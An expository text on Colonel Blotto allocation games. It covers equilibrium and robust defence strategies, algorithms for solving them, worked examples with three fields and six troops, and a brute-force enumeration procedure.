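For the toy game with two fields and two troops on each side, this gives 2 × 4/6 = 4/3, as before. The gain is much larger with ten fields and 100 troops on each side. An open defence can guarantee one field there, while a hidden one gives an expected 110/21, or about 5.24.

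### Turning the spread into real allocations

The defender has only six troops with which to produce the spread, so it needs allocations that each total six and together contain every number from 0 to 4 equally often. It cannot draw each garrison separately, because three independent draws from 0 to 4 could total anything from 0 to 12.

With an even number of fields, pairing solves the problem. One field in each pair gets j troops and the other gets M − j, with j drawn evenly from 0 to M. With an odd number of fields, three of them need triples and the rest can go in pairs. Dziubiński sets out Hart's tables for such triples. The one for 12 troops on three fields has these rows:

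(0,4,8), (2,6,4), (4,8,0), (0,6,6), (2,8,2)

Halving every number gives (0,2,4), (1,3,2), (2,4,0), (0,3,3) and (1,4,1), which is the running mixture before shuffling.

Hart's tables use even numbers because in his version a draw counts for neither side. In that version, with six troops on three fields, shuffling (0,2,4) is optimal by itself. If the defender instead keeps a field when it is drawn, the same shuffle guarantees only 5/3 fields, because one attacker takes an empty field just as two would. The other rows of the running mixture make up the shortfall.

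*An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024) gives the general condition for moving from General Lotto to Blotto: the spreads on the separate fields must come from one feasible joint distribution. Sometimes no such distribution exists, often for simple arithmetic reasons. In Hart's version with six troops and three fields, an even spread over 1 and 3 is as good a General Lotto strategy as an even spread over 0, 2 and 4. But no Blotto player can produce the spread over 1 and 3, because three odd numbers can't add up to six.

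A shortage of troops can also make a spread impossible. Suppose draws still count for neither side and the stronger side has ten troops on three fields. According to results that Dziubiński collects and extends, the weaker side then has only one optimal General Lotto spread, which puts 0, 2, 4 or 6 troops on each field. A weaker side with eight troops can produce this spread, but one with seven cannot, because even numbers do not add up to seven, and one with four cannot, because the spread sometimes requires six troops on a single field.

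In such cases the General Lotto solution does not provide a Blotto equilibrium. Dziubiński solves the seven-troop case by changing the auxiliary game so that the weaker side must use odd garrisons at least one third of the time. Any real allocation of seven troops to three fields meets this condition, because at least one of the three garrisons must be odd. Nobody has a general formula for the range of unequal games that includes the four-troop case, but a computer can solve any particular game of that size.

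### Solving larger games by computer

For the running example, the defender's linear program has 28 probabilities and 28 conditions, one for each attack. With more troops and fields, the program quickly becomes too large to write down. Lee counts about 10 million ways to allocate 20 troops to ten fields, and about 4.3 trillion ways to allocate 100 troops to them.

In 2016 Ahmadinejad, Dehghani and colleagues found a way to avoid listing them all. The expected result depends only on how likely each garrison size is on each field, as in the calculation of 1.8. For 100 troops on ten fields, that takes only 1,010 numbers. But their program must also ensure that real allocations can produce those numbers, the same difficulty as in Hart's method. This required exponentially many conditions, and the solving time grew as N¹²K⁴ for N troops and K fields. Behnezhad, Dehghani and colleagues (2016),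 in *Faster and Simpler Algorithm for Optimal Strategies of Blotto Game*, judged this program "practically impossible to run".

They replaced it with a program based on a network. Each point (i, j) in the network means that the defender has placed j troops on the first i fields. An arrow from (i − 1, j) to (i, l) means that it sends l − j troops to field i. Every allocation is a path from (0, 0) to (n, D). For example, (0,2,4) is the path

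(0,0) → (1,0) → (2,2) → (3,6)

A mixed strategy is a flow of one unit of probability through the network, divided among the paths. The only conditions are that no arrow carries a negative amount and that the flow into each intermediate point equals the flow out.

Any flow that meets these conditions corresponds to a mixed strategy. To recover one, the defender picks any path that still carries flow and finds the smallest flow on any of its arrows. The defender assigns that amount as the probability of the path's allocation, subtracts it from every arrow on the path, and repeats until no flow is left. Each round empties at least one arrow, so the strategy uses no more allocations than there are arrows.

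The program also has to find the attacker's best reply. The flow determines the damage each number of attackers would do on each field, and an attack is a path through the attacker's own network. The program works through that network field by field, recording the most damage the attacker could have done by each point. It then chooses the flow that minimises the most damage the attacker could do across all the fields.

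The numbers of variables and conditions both grow as N²K. The journal version, *Fast and Simple Solutions of Blotto Games* (Behnezhad, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022), proves that the number of conditions can't grow more slowly in any linear program for the general problem. On a dual-core computer, the 2016 program took under four seconds to solve a game with ten fields and 20 troops on each side, and just over nine minutes with 20 fields and 30 troops on each side.

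Fictitious play, which Brown and Robinson introduced in 1951, is an older approach that needs no linear program. The two sides play the game repeatedly, and in each round each side chooses the single allocation that does best against the mix of allocations its opponent has used so far. In zero-sum games, these mixes approach optimal strategies. Each round also gives an upper and a lower bound on the game's value, so the user can stop when the bounds are close enough.

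Lee made this practical for Blotto by noticing that a side only has to count how often its opponent has sent each number of troops to each field, rather than remember whole allocations. It can then build the best reply one field at a time, so the rounds take no longer as the history grows. In one of Lee's tests, eight defenders faced six attackers on five fields, with draws going to the defender. After 2,000 rounds, which took less than three seconds, the expected loss was between 1.407 and 1.477 fields.

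The gap between the bounds closes more slowly as the rounds go on. In Lee's tests with many fields, it shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it took about four times as many rounds. With 200 defenders and 150 attackers on five fields, 2,000 rounds took 83 seconds and narrowed the expected loss to between 1.686 and 2.012. Fictitious play suits a planner who can accept a rough answer, while the network program gives an exact one.

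All these methods need the attacker's best reply to be easy to compute, which is true only if troops are interchangeable. Dehghani, Saleh and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Analyses of the Electoral College*, study troops whose strength varies from field to field, such as submarines and tanks. They prove that finding a best reply is then NP-complete, and that even a rough approximation is hard to find.

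The methods also need the two sides' interests to be exactly opposed. In *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games*, Pollatos and Kontogiannis (2026) let the two sides value results differently. Even with two battlefields, computing a close approximation to an equilibrium can then be PPAD-hard, and no fast method is known for such problems. A defender can still compute its own guarantee by treating the attacker as if it wanted only to do damage, but the strategy that secures this guarantee need not be equilibrium play.

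### When troops are divisible

When troops are divisible, the table and the network are both infinite, but Hart's approach still works in many cases. In the running example, each garrison is then equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 4, and the defender must coordinate the three amounts so that they always total six.

In *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*, Bichler and Ghosh (2026) give a fast method for this coordination. If the field values add up to 1 and the weaker side has b times the stronger side's force, the method produces an exact equilibrium whenever no field is worth more than b/2. Perchet and colleagues had shown that both sides can produce their General Lotto spreads exactly when this condition holds. The running example meets it, since each field is worth 1/3 and b/2 is 1/2.

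Bichler and Ghosh show that for other games, dividing the troops into units and solving the whole-number version can fail, however small the units are. In the divisible game, any extra amount turns a draw between equal forces into a win. In the whole-number version, each such win takes a full extra unit, so an attacker may not have enough troops for several at once. In their example with two fields, the whole-number version has an equilibrium from which one player could gain 1/12 of the total value by using a fractional number of units.

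The paper's own method accounts for these narrow wins. Once the defender has chosen a finite list of possible garrisons for each field, the only attacks that matter are those that, on each field, match a listed garrison, go just above one, or send nothing. The attacker has enough troops for a combination if the garrisons it matches or beats total less than its force. If they total exactly its force, it can match them all but beat none. A finite set of attacks therefore covers every possible reply.

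The list can also be short. Bichler and Ghosh start from an unknown near-optimal strategy and round each garrison down to one of a few levels, spaced evenly by probability instead of by number of troops. Rounding down never exceeds the troop limit and raises the attacker's expected gain only slightly.

The algorithm then improves both sides' strategies over many rounds. In each round, it adjusts the spread on each field towards garrisons that have done well and selects a complete allocation within the troop limit. It chooses these allocations to keep their overall mix close to the spreads, which requires solving a knapsack problem like the attacker's in the open game. The final strategy picks one of the selected allocations at random, so the defender can always carry out the one drawn.

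The user sets a tolerance ε, and the method returns a pair of strategies such that neither side can gain more than ε of the total value by switching strategy. The running time grows polynomially with the length of the input and with 1/ε. No earlier method had done this for divisible troops with arbitrary forces and field values.

### How many allocations must the defender prepare?

A defender may need to build shelters, roads or supply lines in advance for every allocation it might draw. Behnezhad and colleagues (2019) treat this preparation as a reason to look for good strategies that randomise over few allocations.

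The running mixture, with all its orderings, uses 18 different allocations, but the defender can get the same guarantee with only five. It plays each of the following with probability 1/5:

(0,3,3), (1,1,4), (2,4,0), (3,2,1), (4,0,2)

In this list, each field gets every garrison size from 0 to 4 exactly once, so the spread on each field is unchanged and the guarantee is still 1.8.

A defender who can prepare only two or three allocations does worse, but still gains a lot over a fixed defence.

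| Allocations prepared | Highest guarantee | One way to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | any allocation |
| 2 | 1.5 | (1,1,4) and (3,3,0), probability 1/2 each |
| 3 | 5/3 | (0,2,4), (2,4,0) and (4,0,2), probability 1/3 each |
| 5 or more | 1.8 | the five above, probability 1/5 each |

To see why two or three allocations can do no better, note that both sides have six troops. Unless an attack copies the defence exactly, it must have the larger force somewhere, so it takes at least one field. Now let p be the probability of the defender's likeliest allocation. At least three attacks take two fields from that allocation, and the defender's one or two other allocations cannot match all of them. The attacker uses one that matches none, and takes at least

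2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p

fields on average. With two allocations p is at least 1/2, and with three it is at least 1/3, which gives the limits in the table. A similar argument shows that four allocations can guarantee no more than 1.75, so five is the smallest number that reaches the full value.

Preparing a second allocation gains the defender 0.5 out of a total gain of 0.8, and a third adds only 0.17. If preparing each extra allocation takes a lot of resources, a defender might reasonably stop at two.

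Larger games do not necessarily need huge numbers of allocations either. With ten fields and 100 troops on each side, the defender can draw j evenly from 0 to 20 and play

(j, 20 − j, j, 20 − j, j, 20 − j, j, 20 − j, j, 20 − j)

Randomising over these 21 allocations, out of about 4.3 trillion, is enough to guarantee the full 5.24 fields on average. This works for the expected number of fields held because that number depends only on the probability of each garrison size on each field. The chance of holding a majority also depends on which garrison sizes occur together across fields.

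Finding the best short list is harder without such a pattern. For tables in general, it is NP-hard to decide whether an equilibrium with a limited number of rows exists, even when the players' interests are exactly opposed. In Blotto with divisible troops, fast methods for finding a good fixed defence rely on the fact that the average of two good allocations is also good, but Behnezhad and colleagues show that this property fails for mixtures of a few allocations.

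The paper's example has two equal fields and two troops on each side, with draws going to the attacker. A defender who tosses a coin between (2,0) and (0,2) keeps at least one field with probability 1/2. Listing the two allocations in the opposite order gives an equally good strategy. But averaging the two lists entry by entry gives (1,1) in both entries, so the attack (1,1) takes both fields.

Behnezhad and colleagues deal with this by dividing the possible lists into regions, according to which allocation puts more troops on each field. Within a region, any average of good lists is also good, so a linear program can search it. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of fields, but when the fields have equal value, many regions are copies of each other, so the computer needs to search only a manageable number. When the fields differ in value, they give methods that, for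 any fixed number of allocations, come as close to the best result as the user likes.

A defender who randomises must choose how often to play each allocation, as well as the allocations themselves. Behnezhad and colleagues show that a defender who wants to reach a set result as often as possible can play two or three allocations equally often. With four allocations, unequal probabilities can do better.

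## Why can a robust choice differ from equilibrium play?

When both sides move in secret and one side's gain is the other's loss, robust play and equilibrium play are the same, because every equilibrium strategy gives defenders the highest average payoff they can guarantee. Paarporn and Marden compare this to robust control in engineering, where a designer looks for the controller that best limits the damage from the worst possible disturbance.

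A robust choice can differ from equilibrium play if the defender cares about something other than its average result, or if the attacker has aims besides doing damage. Some games have no equilibrium, although the defender still has a best guarantee. Even where the two agree, knowing the equilibrium does little to help the defender choose a particular allocation.

### Equilibrium does not single out an allocation

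Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski, in *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game*, call the set of equilibria "excessively large". They study equal forces of D troops on n equal fields, where an even split gives each field D/n troops. They prove that any allocation giving no field more than twice that number has a positive probability in some equilibrium. The proof assumes that n is even and divides D.

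The proof works by swapping garrisons between allocations. With eight troops on four fields, one equilibrium strategy sends four troops to each pair of fields and divides them at random, so it plays (3,1,1,3) and (1,3,3,1) equally often. Swapping the garrisons on the second and fourth fields between these two allocations gives (3,3,1,1) and (1,1,3,3). Each field still gets each garrison size as often as before, so every attack does the same average damage. The new mixture is therefore also an equilibrium strategy, and it includes (3,3,1,1).

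The same rule holds in the running example, even though it has an odd number of fields. The fair share is two troops, so an allocation qualifies if no field gets more than four.

| Garrisons | Orderings | Average fields kept against the attacker's 0-to-4 mixture | In some equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 and 2 | 1 | 1.8 | yes |
| 3, 2 and 1 | 6 | 1.8 | yes |
| 3, 3 and 0 | 3 | 1.8 | yes |
| 4, 1 and 1 | 3 | 1.8 | yes |
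| 4, 2 and 0 | 6 | 1.8 | yes |
| 5, 1 and 0 | 6 | 1.6 | no |
| 6, 0 and 0 | 3 | 1.4 | no |

The 1.8-field mixture from the previous section uses every qualifying list except (2,2,2). Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski give another mixture for the same numbers of troops and fields. It plays (2,2,2) with probability 1/10, each ordering of (3,3,0) and (4,1,1) with probability 1/10, and each ordering of (4,2,0) with probability 1/20. This mixture also puts 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 troops on each field equally often, so it too guarantees 1.8 fields.

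The last two rows fail because the attacker's mixture never sends more than four troops to a field, so a fifth defender there is wasted. Optimal strategies are interchangeable, so every allocation used in an optimal defence must be a best reply to this attack, which leaves 19 of the 28 allocations.

Belonging to an equilibrium does not make an allocation any safer to play openly, since all 28 guarantee just one field.

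Game theorists often narrow down a large set of strategies by discarding any that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. With six troops on each side, this method eliminates none of the defender's 28 allocations. The defender keeps all three fields only by matching the attack exactly, so each allocation is the unique best reply to the attack it matches.

Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski find the same problem in a game with 120 troops on six fields, where a drawn field counts for neither side. They simulated 50 million rounds of fictitious play to see which allocations would survive a long period of learning. The resulting mixture still used 11,008 of the 436,140 possible lists of garrisons. *Two notes on the blotto game* (2012) suggests another approach, choosing equilibria that are robust to a small difference in the two sides' resources.

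### When the defender needs a certain number of fields

Equilibrium strategies with the same guaranteed average can give very different chances of holding a majority. In the running example, where the defender never keeps fewer than one field and keeps all three only in an exact match, the average number kept is

1 + (chance of keeping at least two) + (chance of an exact match)

If an attack holds the defender to an average of 1.8 fields, the defender's chance of a majority is 0.8 minus the chance of an exact match. The attacker can reduce this chance of a majority by copying the defender's most likely allocation. That attack sometimes takes no fields, but it takes two fields more often than other attacks.

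| Defence | Probability of the likeliest allocation | Guaranteed average | Guaranteed chance of a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five allocations, equally likely | 1/5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski's mixture | 1/10 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| The 1.8-field mixture with all 18 orderings | 1/15 | 1.8 | 11/15, or about 0.73 |

Five allocations are enough to achieve the best average alone. To reach 11/15 as well, the defender needs at least 15, because it can't play any allocation with probability above 1/15. Fifteen are enough if it plays each of these with probability 1/15: the three orderings of (3,3,0), the three orderings of (4,1,1), the six orderings of (4,2,0), and the allocations (3,2,1), (2,1,3) and (1,3,2). Every field then still gets each number of troops from 0 to 4 equally often.

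No defence can guarantee a majority with probability above 11/15. To prove this, suppose the attacker plays (3,3,0) with probability 2/5, (4,2,0) with probability 2/5 and (4,1,1) with probability 1/5, each in random order. Any ordering of (3,2,1), (3,3,0), (4,1,1) or (4,2,0) then gives the defender a majority with probability 11/15. The probability is 2/3 with (5,1,0), 3/5 with (2,2,2) and 8/15 with (6,0,0). The even split, (2,2,2), can be part of a defence with the best average but not of one with the best chance of a majority.

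Behnezhad and colleagues (2019) call a strategy (u, p)-maximin if its payoff is at least u with probability at least p against every opposing strategy. The mixture with all 18 orderings is therefore (2, 11/15)-maximin. In a US presidential election, u would be 270 electoral votes.

In an example from the paper, the defender has four troops and the attacker has six. The first three fields are worth 5 each and the fourth is worth 10. The attacker takes drawn fields in this example, so it can take everything by copying any single allocation it sees. The defender needs to hold a value of at least 10, and it randomises as follows.

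| Allocation | Probability |
|---|---|
| (0,0,0,4) | 2/5 |
| (1,1,2,0) | 1/5 |
| (1,2,1,0) | 1/5 |
| (2,1,1,0) | 1/5 |

The first allocation succeeds by holding the large field, and each of the others succeeds if it holds at least two small fields. To check the guarantee, consider how many troops the attacker sends to the large field:

- With three or fewer there, (0,0,0,4) succeeds, so the defender's chance is at least 2/5.
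- With four or more there, the attacker has at most two troops for the small fields. It can defeat (1,1,2,0) by sending one troop to each of the first two fields, but the other two allocations then lose only one small field each and still succeed. By symmetry, no attack of this kind defeats more than one of the three allocations, so the defender's chance is again at least 2/5.

The attack (2,2,2,0) defeats all three of the small-field allocations, so this strategy guarantees exactly 2/5.

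The unequal probabilities matter because every attack fails against either (0,0,0,4) or at least two of the other three allocations, so (0,0,0,4) should be as likely as any two of the others together. If all four were equally likely, the attack (2,2,2,0) would cut the defender's chance of success to 1/4. Behnezhad and colleagues checked by computer that no four allocations played equally often can guarantee more than 1/4.

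With only two allocations, by contrast, the defender never needs to mix them unequally. If a mix succeeds more than half the time against every attack, the likelier allocation must succeed against every attack, so the defender can play that one alone. If the mix guarantees a lower but still positive chance of success, at least one of the two allocations succeeds against each attack, so playing them equally often guarantees a chance of at least 1/2.

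In the same example, a defender who can prepare seven allocations can do better than 2/5. It plays (0,0,0,4) with probability 7/16, each of the three small-field allocations above with probability 1/8, and each of (2,2,0,0), (2,0,2,0) and (0,2,2,0) with probability 1/16. If the attacker sends at least four troops to the large field, it has at most two left, which can defeat either one of the allocations played with probability 1/8 or two of those played with probability 1/16. The six small-field allocations have a total probability of 9/16, and either attack removes 1/8 of probability from that total, so the defender still succeeds with probability 7/16.

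### Protecting the weakest field

A defender may instead want every field to have a reasonable chance of survival. In *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games*, Afiouni, Černý and colleagues (2025) study a model in which the two sides allocate troops and then play a smaller game on each field. One aim they consider is to maximize the lowest expected result on any field. In the running example, which has no smaller games, this means maximizing the lowest probability of keeping any one field.

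The 1.8-field mixture does badly by this measure because its guarantee for the weakest field is zero. It never puts more than four troops on a field, so an attacker who sends five or more to one field is certain to take it.

The defender can keep a field against six attackers only by posting all six of its troops there. It can do this on only one field at a time, so the probabilities of keeping each of the three fields against such an attack add up to at most 1, and the lowest is at most 1/3. The defender reaches 1/3 by playing (6,0,0) in random order. The best defence of the weakest field therefore uses only allocations that no equilibrium uses when the aim is to keep as many fields as possible.

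This protection lowers the guaranteed average from 1.8 fields to one, because the attack (2,2,2) always takes both fields that the shuffled (6,0,0) leaves empty. Shuffling (6,0,0) makes sense when permanently exposing one site would be unacceptable, for example because residents would leave an area that never had any chance of protection.

### When the attacker wants something else

An attacker may value targets differently from the defender. For example, a terrorist group may prefer attacking a famous building to attacking a power station, even if losing the power station would hurt the state more. The game is then no longer zero-sum, and the defender can use what it knows about the attacker's preferences.

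Defending one target also makes others more attractive. In *Games and Terrorism*, Sandler and Siqueira (2008) give the example of metal detectors, which airports installed in January 1973. Skyjackings fell sharply, but kidnappings and other hostage-taking increased greatly. A planner who treats the probability of attack on each site as fixed will miss this effect.

Powell analyses a defender who allocates resources first and an attacker who then chooses where to strike. In equilibrium, the defender always chooses the one allocation that minimises the attacker's highest possible payoff. The defender acts as if it wanted only to frustrate the attacker, although it actually wants to limit its own losses.

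In Sandler and Siqueira's account of Powell's earlier work, site i has defensive resources dᵢ, and an attack there succeeds with probability vᵢ(dᵢ), which falls as dᵢ rises. If the attack succeeds, the attacker gains Gᵢ and the defender loses Lᵢ. The attacker strikes the site with the highest expected gain, Gᵢvᵢ(dᵢ).

Let d* be the allocation that minimises the attacker's highest payoff, and call that payoff m. Every site that d* defends then gives the attacker exactly m. If one gave less, the defender could lower the highest payoff by moving some of its resources from that site to the sites that give m.

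If the defender chooses a different allocation, at least one defended site has fewer resources than under d*, so attacking it gives the attacker more than m. The attacker therefore strikes a site where both the chance of success and the defender's expected loss are greater than under d*.

Under d* the attacker is indifferent between several sites, and in equilibrium it strikes the one where the defender loses least. This doesn't require goodwill from the attacker, because the defender could make it strictly prefer that site by moving a tiny amount of resources away from it.

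An example shows how the equilibrium choice differs from one robust to every attack. The defender has six units of divisible resources to split between two sites, and each unit placed at a site lowers an attack's chance of success there by ten percentage points. If an attack on site 1 succeeds, the defender loses 20 and the attacker gains 5. If an attack on site 2 succeeds, the defender loses 10 and the attacker gains 9.

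| Allocation | Attacker's expected gain at site 1 / site 2 | Defender's expected loss at site 1 / site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | 4.5 / 4.5 | 18 / 5 |
| (5⅓, ⅔) | 2.33 / 8.4 | 9.33 / 9.33 |

The equilibrium allocation is (1, 5). The attacker strikes site 2, and the defender's expected loss is 5. The defender leaves site 1, its more valuable site, almost undefended because the attacker has little interest in it.

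The equilibrium allocation, (1, 5), is robust only if the defender has judged the attacker's aims correctly. If the attacker turns out to prefer site 1, the defender faces a loss of 18. A defender who wants protection from every possible attack should choose (5⅓, ⅔), which limits its expected loss to 9.33 at either site.

*A sequentially variant Blotto game with one-sided and incomplete information* relaxes that requirement by assuming the defender knows only a range of possible attacker values. If the equilibrium defence covers both sites, the attacker is more likely to attack the site where the defender expects to lose less. The defender can still make an attack on a particular site more likely, but can't guarantee it.

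Results like these also depend on the rule for who wins each site. Hausken (2012), in *On the impossibility of deterrence in sequential Colonel Blotto games*, gives both sides fixed resources and makes a side's chance of winning a site depend on its share of the resources there (a ratio rule). The second mover is then never deterred, whereas in Powell's model it can be.

When the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, the defender can gain by publicising its defences, because this can steer the attacker towards less valuable targets. Revealing an allocation can never help in this way in a zero-sum game. Sandler and Siqueira report that in two models from 2007, the defender does at least as well by moving first as by moving at the same time as the attacker.

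The robust choice and the equilibrium choice can agree in some of these games. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* considers guards who follow schedules, each covering a set of targets. If every subset of the targets in an allowed schedule is also an allowed schedule, the best strategy to commit to is also an equilibrium strategy when the attacker has not observed it, so the defender can use it in either case. The two choices can differ when the attacker can strike several targets at once, as in Blotto.

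### Games without an equilibrium

Von Neumann's theorem guarantees an equilibrium when the result is an average over a finite table of payoffs. A game whose aims or rules don't fit this pattern may have no equilibrium, even if the two sides' interests are exactly opposed.

The running example has no equilibrium when the result is the probability of keeping the weakest field. The defender cannot guarantee more than 1/3, so an equilibrium could not give it more than that. But whatever mixture the attacker uses, the defender has a reply that keeps every field with a probability above 1/3:

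- Suppose the attacker sometimes sends nobody to a certain field. The defender plays (6,0,0) in random order, but posts its troops on that field slightly less often than on the other two. Those two fields now have chances above 1/3, and the first makes up the difference when nobody attacks it.
- Suppose the attacker always attacks all three fields. No field then faces more than four troops, so a garrison of four is always safe. If some field sometimes faces a single attacker, the defender plays (4,1,1) in random order and posts the four troops on that field slightly less often.
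- The only remaining attack is (2,2,2) every time, which the defender can copy to keep all three fields.

Afiouni and colleagues prove that games of this kind may have no equilibrium when both sides allocate whole troops, although each side still has a strategy with the best guarantee. If only the defender allocates troops, an equilibrium always exists. The attacker then chooses only a field and an action there, so the problem can be rewritten as an ordinary average and solved with a linear program.

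Mott and colleagues find a different cause in a model of deterrence, where the attacker's soldiers may refuse to fight. The game has two fields and two soldiers on each side. The defender scores 1 if it keeps both fields, 0 if it keeps one and −1 if it loses both. Each defending soldier can capture one attacker on the same field. The attacking soldiers know how likely each general is to choose each allocation, but not which allocations are drawn. If they expect more than a fraction θ of them to be captured, they all desert and the defender scores 1.

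Let x be the probability that the attacker plays (1,1), and y the probability that the defender does. Each side divides its remaining probability equally between (2,0) and (0,2), since favouring one field would give the opponent something to exploit. The expected share of attackers captured is

(1 + xy)/2

If the soldiers fight, the defender scores 1 when the two allocations match and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is

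xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)/2

Take θ = 0.6. The soldiers then desert whenever xy is greater than 0.2.

The defender can secure 1/3 by setting y = 1/3, which makes its three allocations equally likely. Its expected score is then 1/3 for every x at which the soldiers fight, and 1 if they desert. It cannot secure more, because the attacker can push the score below 1/3 at any other y. If y is higher, the attacker can avoid (1,1) and hold the score to (1 − y)/2. If y is lower, the attacker can play (1,1) as often as its soldiers will tolerate. With y = 0.25, for example, it can set x = 0.8 and reduce the score to 0.275.

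The attacker can hold the defender's score down to 0.4, but not to 1/3. If x is above 0.2, the defender can make the soldiers desert by playing (1,1) every time. The attacker must therefore keep x at 0.2 or below, and the defender can then score (1 − x)/2, which is at least 0.4, by never playing (1,1).

There is no equilibrium because the defender's guarantee, 1/3, would have to equal the attacker's cap, 0.4. The usual theorem does not apply because the result is not a simple average. A small change in either general's probabilities can make the whole attacking force desert. If the attacker sets x = 0.2 and the defender replies with y = 0, the attacker would switch to x = 1, which lowers the score to 0. The defender would then switch to y = 1 and make the soldiers desert, so the attacker would have to change again.

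With these forces, there is no equilibrium when θ is at least 1/2 but less than 2/3. Below 1/2, the defender can always make the soldiers desert, and at 2/3 or above, the attacker can safely use its ordinary equilibrium strategy. If the soldiers see the actual allocations before deciding, the game can again be written as a table and an equilibrium exists.

Mott and colleagues note that repeated play in the gap may never settle, or may settle where at least one general could gain by changing strategy. A defender who wants a guarantee does not need to predict which will happen, because playing the three allocations equally often still secures 1/3.

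### Is a guarantee too cautious?

A robust strategy protects the defender against the most damaging attack, but real attackers make mistakes. Behnezhad and colleagues (2016) justify maximin play in zero-sum games by pointing out that any other strategy may do worse against a rational opponent. This argument is weaker when there is evidence that the opponent is not playing well.

The cautious 1.8-field mixture does equally well against almost every attack that uses all six troops, so many poor attackers take as many fields from it as good ones do. If an attacker always plays (2,2,2), the mixture still keeps only 1.8 fields, but a defender who noticed the habit could copy the attack and keep all three.

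Copying is risky because an attacker who expects (2,2,2) can play (3,3,0) and leave the defender with one field. A defender can limit this risk by copying with probability e and otherwise using the 1.8-field mixture. On average, it then keeps 1.8 + 1.2e fields against the habitual attacker and 1.8 − 0.8e against the most damaging attack. With e = 1/4, it averages 2.1 fields if it has predicted the attacker correctly and 1.6 at worst.

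Whether copying (2,2,2) is worthwhile depends on how reliable the evidence is that the attacker will play it. If the attacker will play either (2,2,2) or the most damaging reply, copying is worthwhile only if the probability of (2,2,2) is above 0.4. Past behaviour may also be misleading, because a clever attacker can play (2,2,2) for a while to draw the defender into copying it.

The same calculation applies when the attacker has its own aims. In the two-site example, a defender using the equilibrium allocation (1, 5) loses 5 if the attacker strikes site 2 and 18 if it strikes site 1. With the cautious allocation, the defender loses 9.33 either way. The equilibrium allocation has the lower expected loss only if the defender is more than two-thirds sure that the attacker will strike site 2.

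## How does brute-force enumeration rank defences?

A computer can rank the defences in a small game by testing each one against every attack. This brute-force method needs no theory of the game and works with any field values, rule for draws or aim. It can also distinguish between allocations that have the same guarantee, as all 28 do in the running example.

### The procedure

The program lists all defences and all attacks, scores every pair, keeps each defence's lowest score and sorts the results.

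```
splits(T, n):
    if n = 1, return the single list (T)
    for k = 0 to T:
        for each rest in splits(T - k, n - 1):
            output k followed by rest

for each defence x in splits(D, n):
    worst[x] = n
    safe[x] = 0
    for each attack y in splits(A, n):
        kept = number of fields i with x[i] >= y[i]
        worst[x] = the smaller of worst[x] and kept
        if kept > n/2, add 1 to safe[x]

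sort the defences by worst, breaking ties by safe
```

The function `splits` picks the number of troops for the first field, then calls itself to divide the rest among the other fields. At the end, `worst` stores the guarantee of each defence, and `safe` stores the number of attacks against which it keeps a majority. If the fields differ in value, `kept` adds up the values of the fields held instead of counting them.

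*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018), which compares allocations that people played in a Blotto game on Facebook, points out that one allocation always gets the same result against another. The scores are therefore exact, with no need to estimate them from repeated play, and the only uncertainty is which attacks will come.

### Counting the allocations

To count the ways of sending T troops to n fields, picture the troops as a row of T dots with n − 1 dividers among them. The dots before the first divider go to the first field, the dots between the first two dividers go to the second field, and so on. The allocation (1,2,3) looks like this:

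● | ● ● | ● ● ●

The row has T + n − 1 places, and choosing which n − 1 of them hold dividers fixes the allocation. The number of allocations is therefore

C(T + n − 1, n − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With six troops on three fields this gives C(8, 2) = 28 defences, and an attacker with five troops has C(7, 2) = 21 attacks. The program scores 28 × 21 = 588 pairs, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The numbers grow quickly in larger games.

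| Troops | Fields | Allocations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 21 |
| 6 | 3 | 28 |
| 100 | 5 | 4,598,126 |
| 120 | 6 | 234,531,275 |
| 100 | 9 | about 352 billion |
| 100 | 10 | about 4.26 trillion |

When the fields are equal, the program can skip defences that differ only in the order of their garrisons, because every attack on one has a reordered twin that does the same damage to the other. *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* gives a way to count the lists that remain. Let p(N, K) be the number of ways to write N as a sum of K positive whole numbers, ignoring order. Then

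p(N, K) = p(N − 1, K − 1) + p(N − K, K)

The first term counts the sums that contain a 1, and the other term counts those that don't. Garrisons can be zero, so the method adds one troop to every field before counting. For six troops on three fields, that gives

p(9, 3) = p(8, 2) + p(6, 3) = 4 + 3 = 7

Four of these seven types leave at least one field empty, and three defend every field.

The program can ignore order on only one side, because the result depends on which attacking force meets which garrison. Against the defence (1,2,3), for example, the attack (2,3,0) takes two fields, but the same forces reordered as (0,2,3) take none. Scoring seven defence types against 21 ordered attacks requires 147 comparisons instead of 588.

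### The ranking in the running example

The table gives the number of attacks against which each type keeps at least two of the three fields.

| Defence | Attacks survived, A = 5 (of 21) | Attacks survived, A = 6 (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| (2,2,2) | 21 | 25 |
| (1,2,3) | 20 | 24 |
| (0,3,3) | 19 | 22 |
| (1,1,4) | 18 | 22 |
| (0,2,4) | 18 | 21 |
| (0,1,5) | 15 | 18 |
| (0,0,6) | 11 | 13 |

It is easy to check one of these counts by hand. Against (1,2,3), an attacker needs 2, 3 and 4 troops to take the respective fields. With six troops, it has these ways to take two of them:

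- Taking fields 1 and 2 requires five troops. The sixth can go to any field, which gives (3,3,0), (2,4,0) and (2,3,1).
- Taking fields 1 and 3 requires all six troops, which gives (2,0,4).
- Taking fields 2 and 3 would require seven troops.

Four attacks defeat the defence, so it survives the other 24.

The same reasoning gives a shortcut for three equal fields and equal forces. To take every field except field k, the attacker must pay the defender's troops on the other two fields plus 2, or D − xₖ + 2 in total. With A = D, that leaves xₖ − 2 spare troops to place anywhere, and the counting formula gives C(xₖ, 2) ways to place them. The attacker cannot afford all three fields, so no attack appears twice in the count. The number of attacks that defeat x is therefore

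C(x₁, 2) + C(x₂, 2) + C(x₃, 2)

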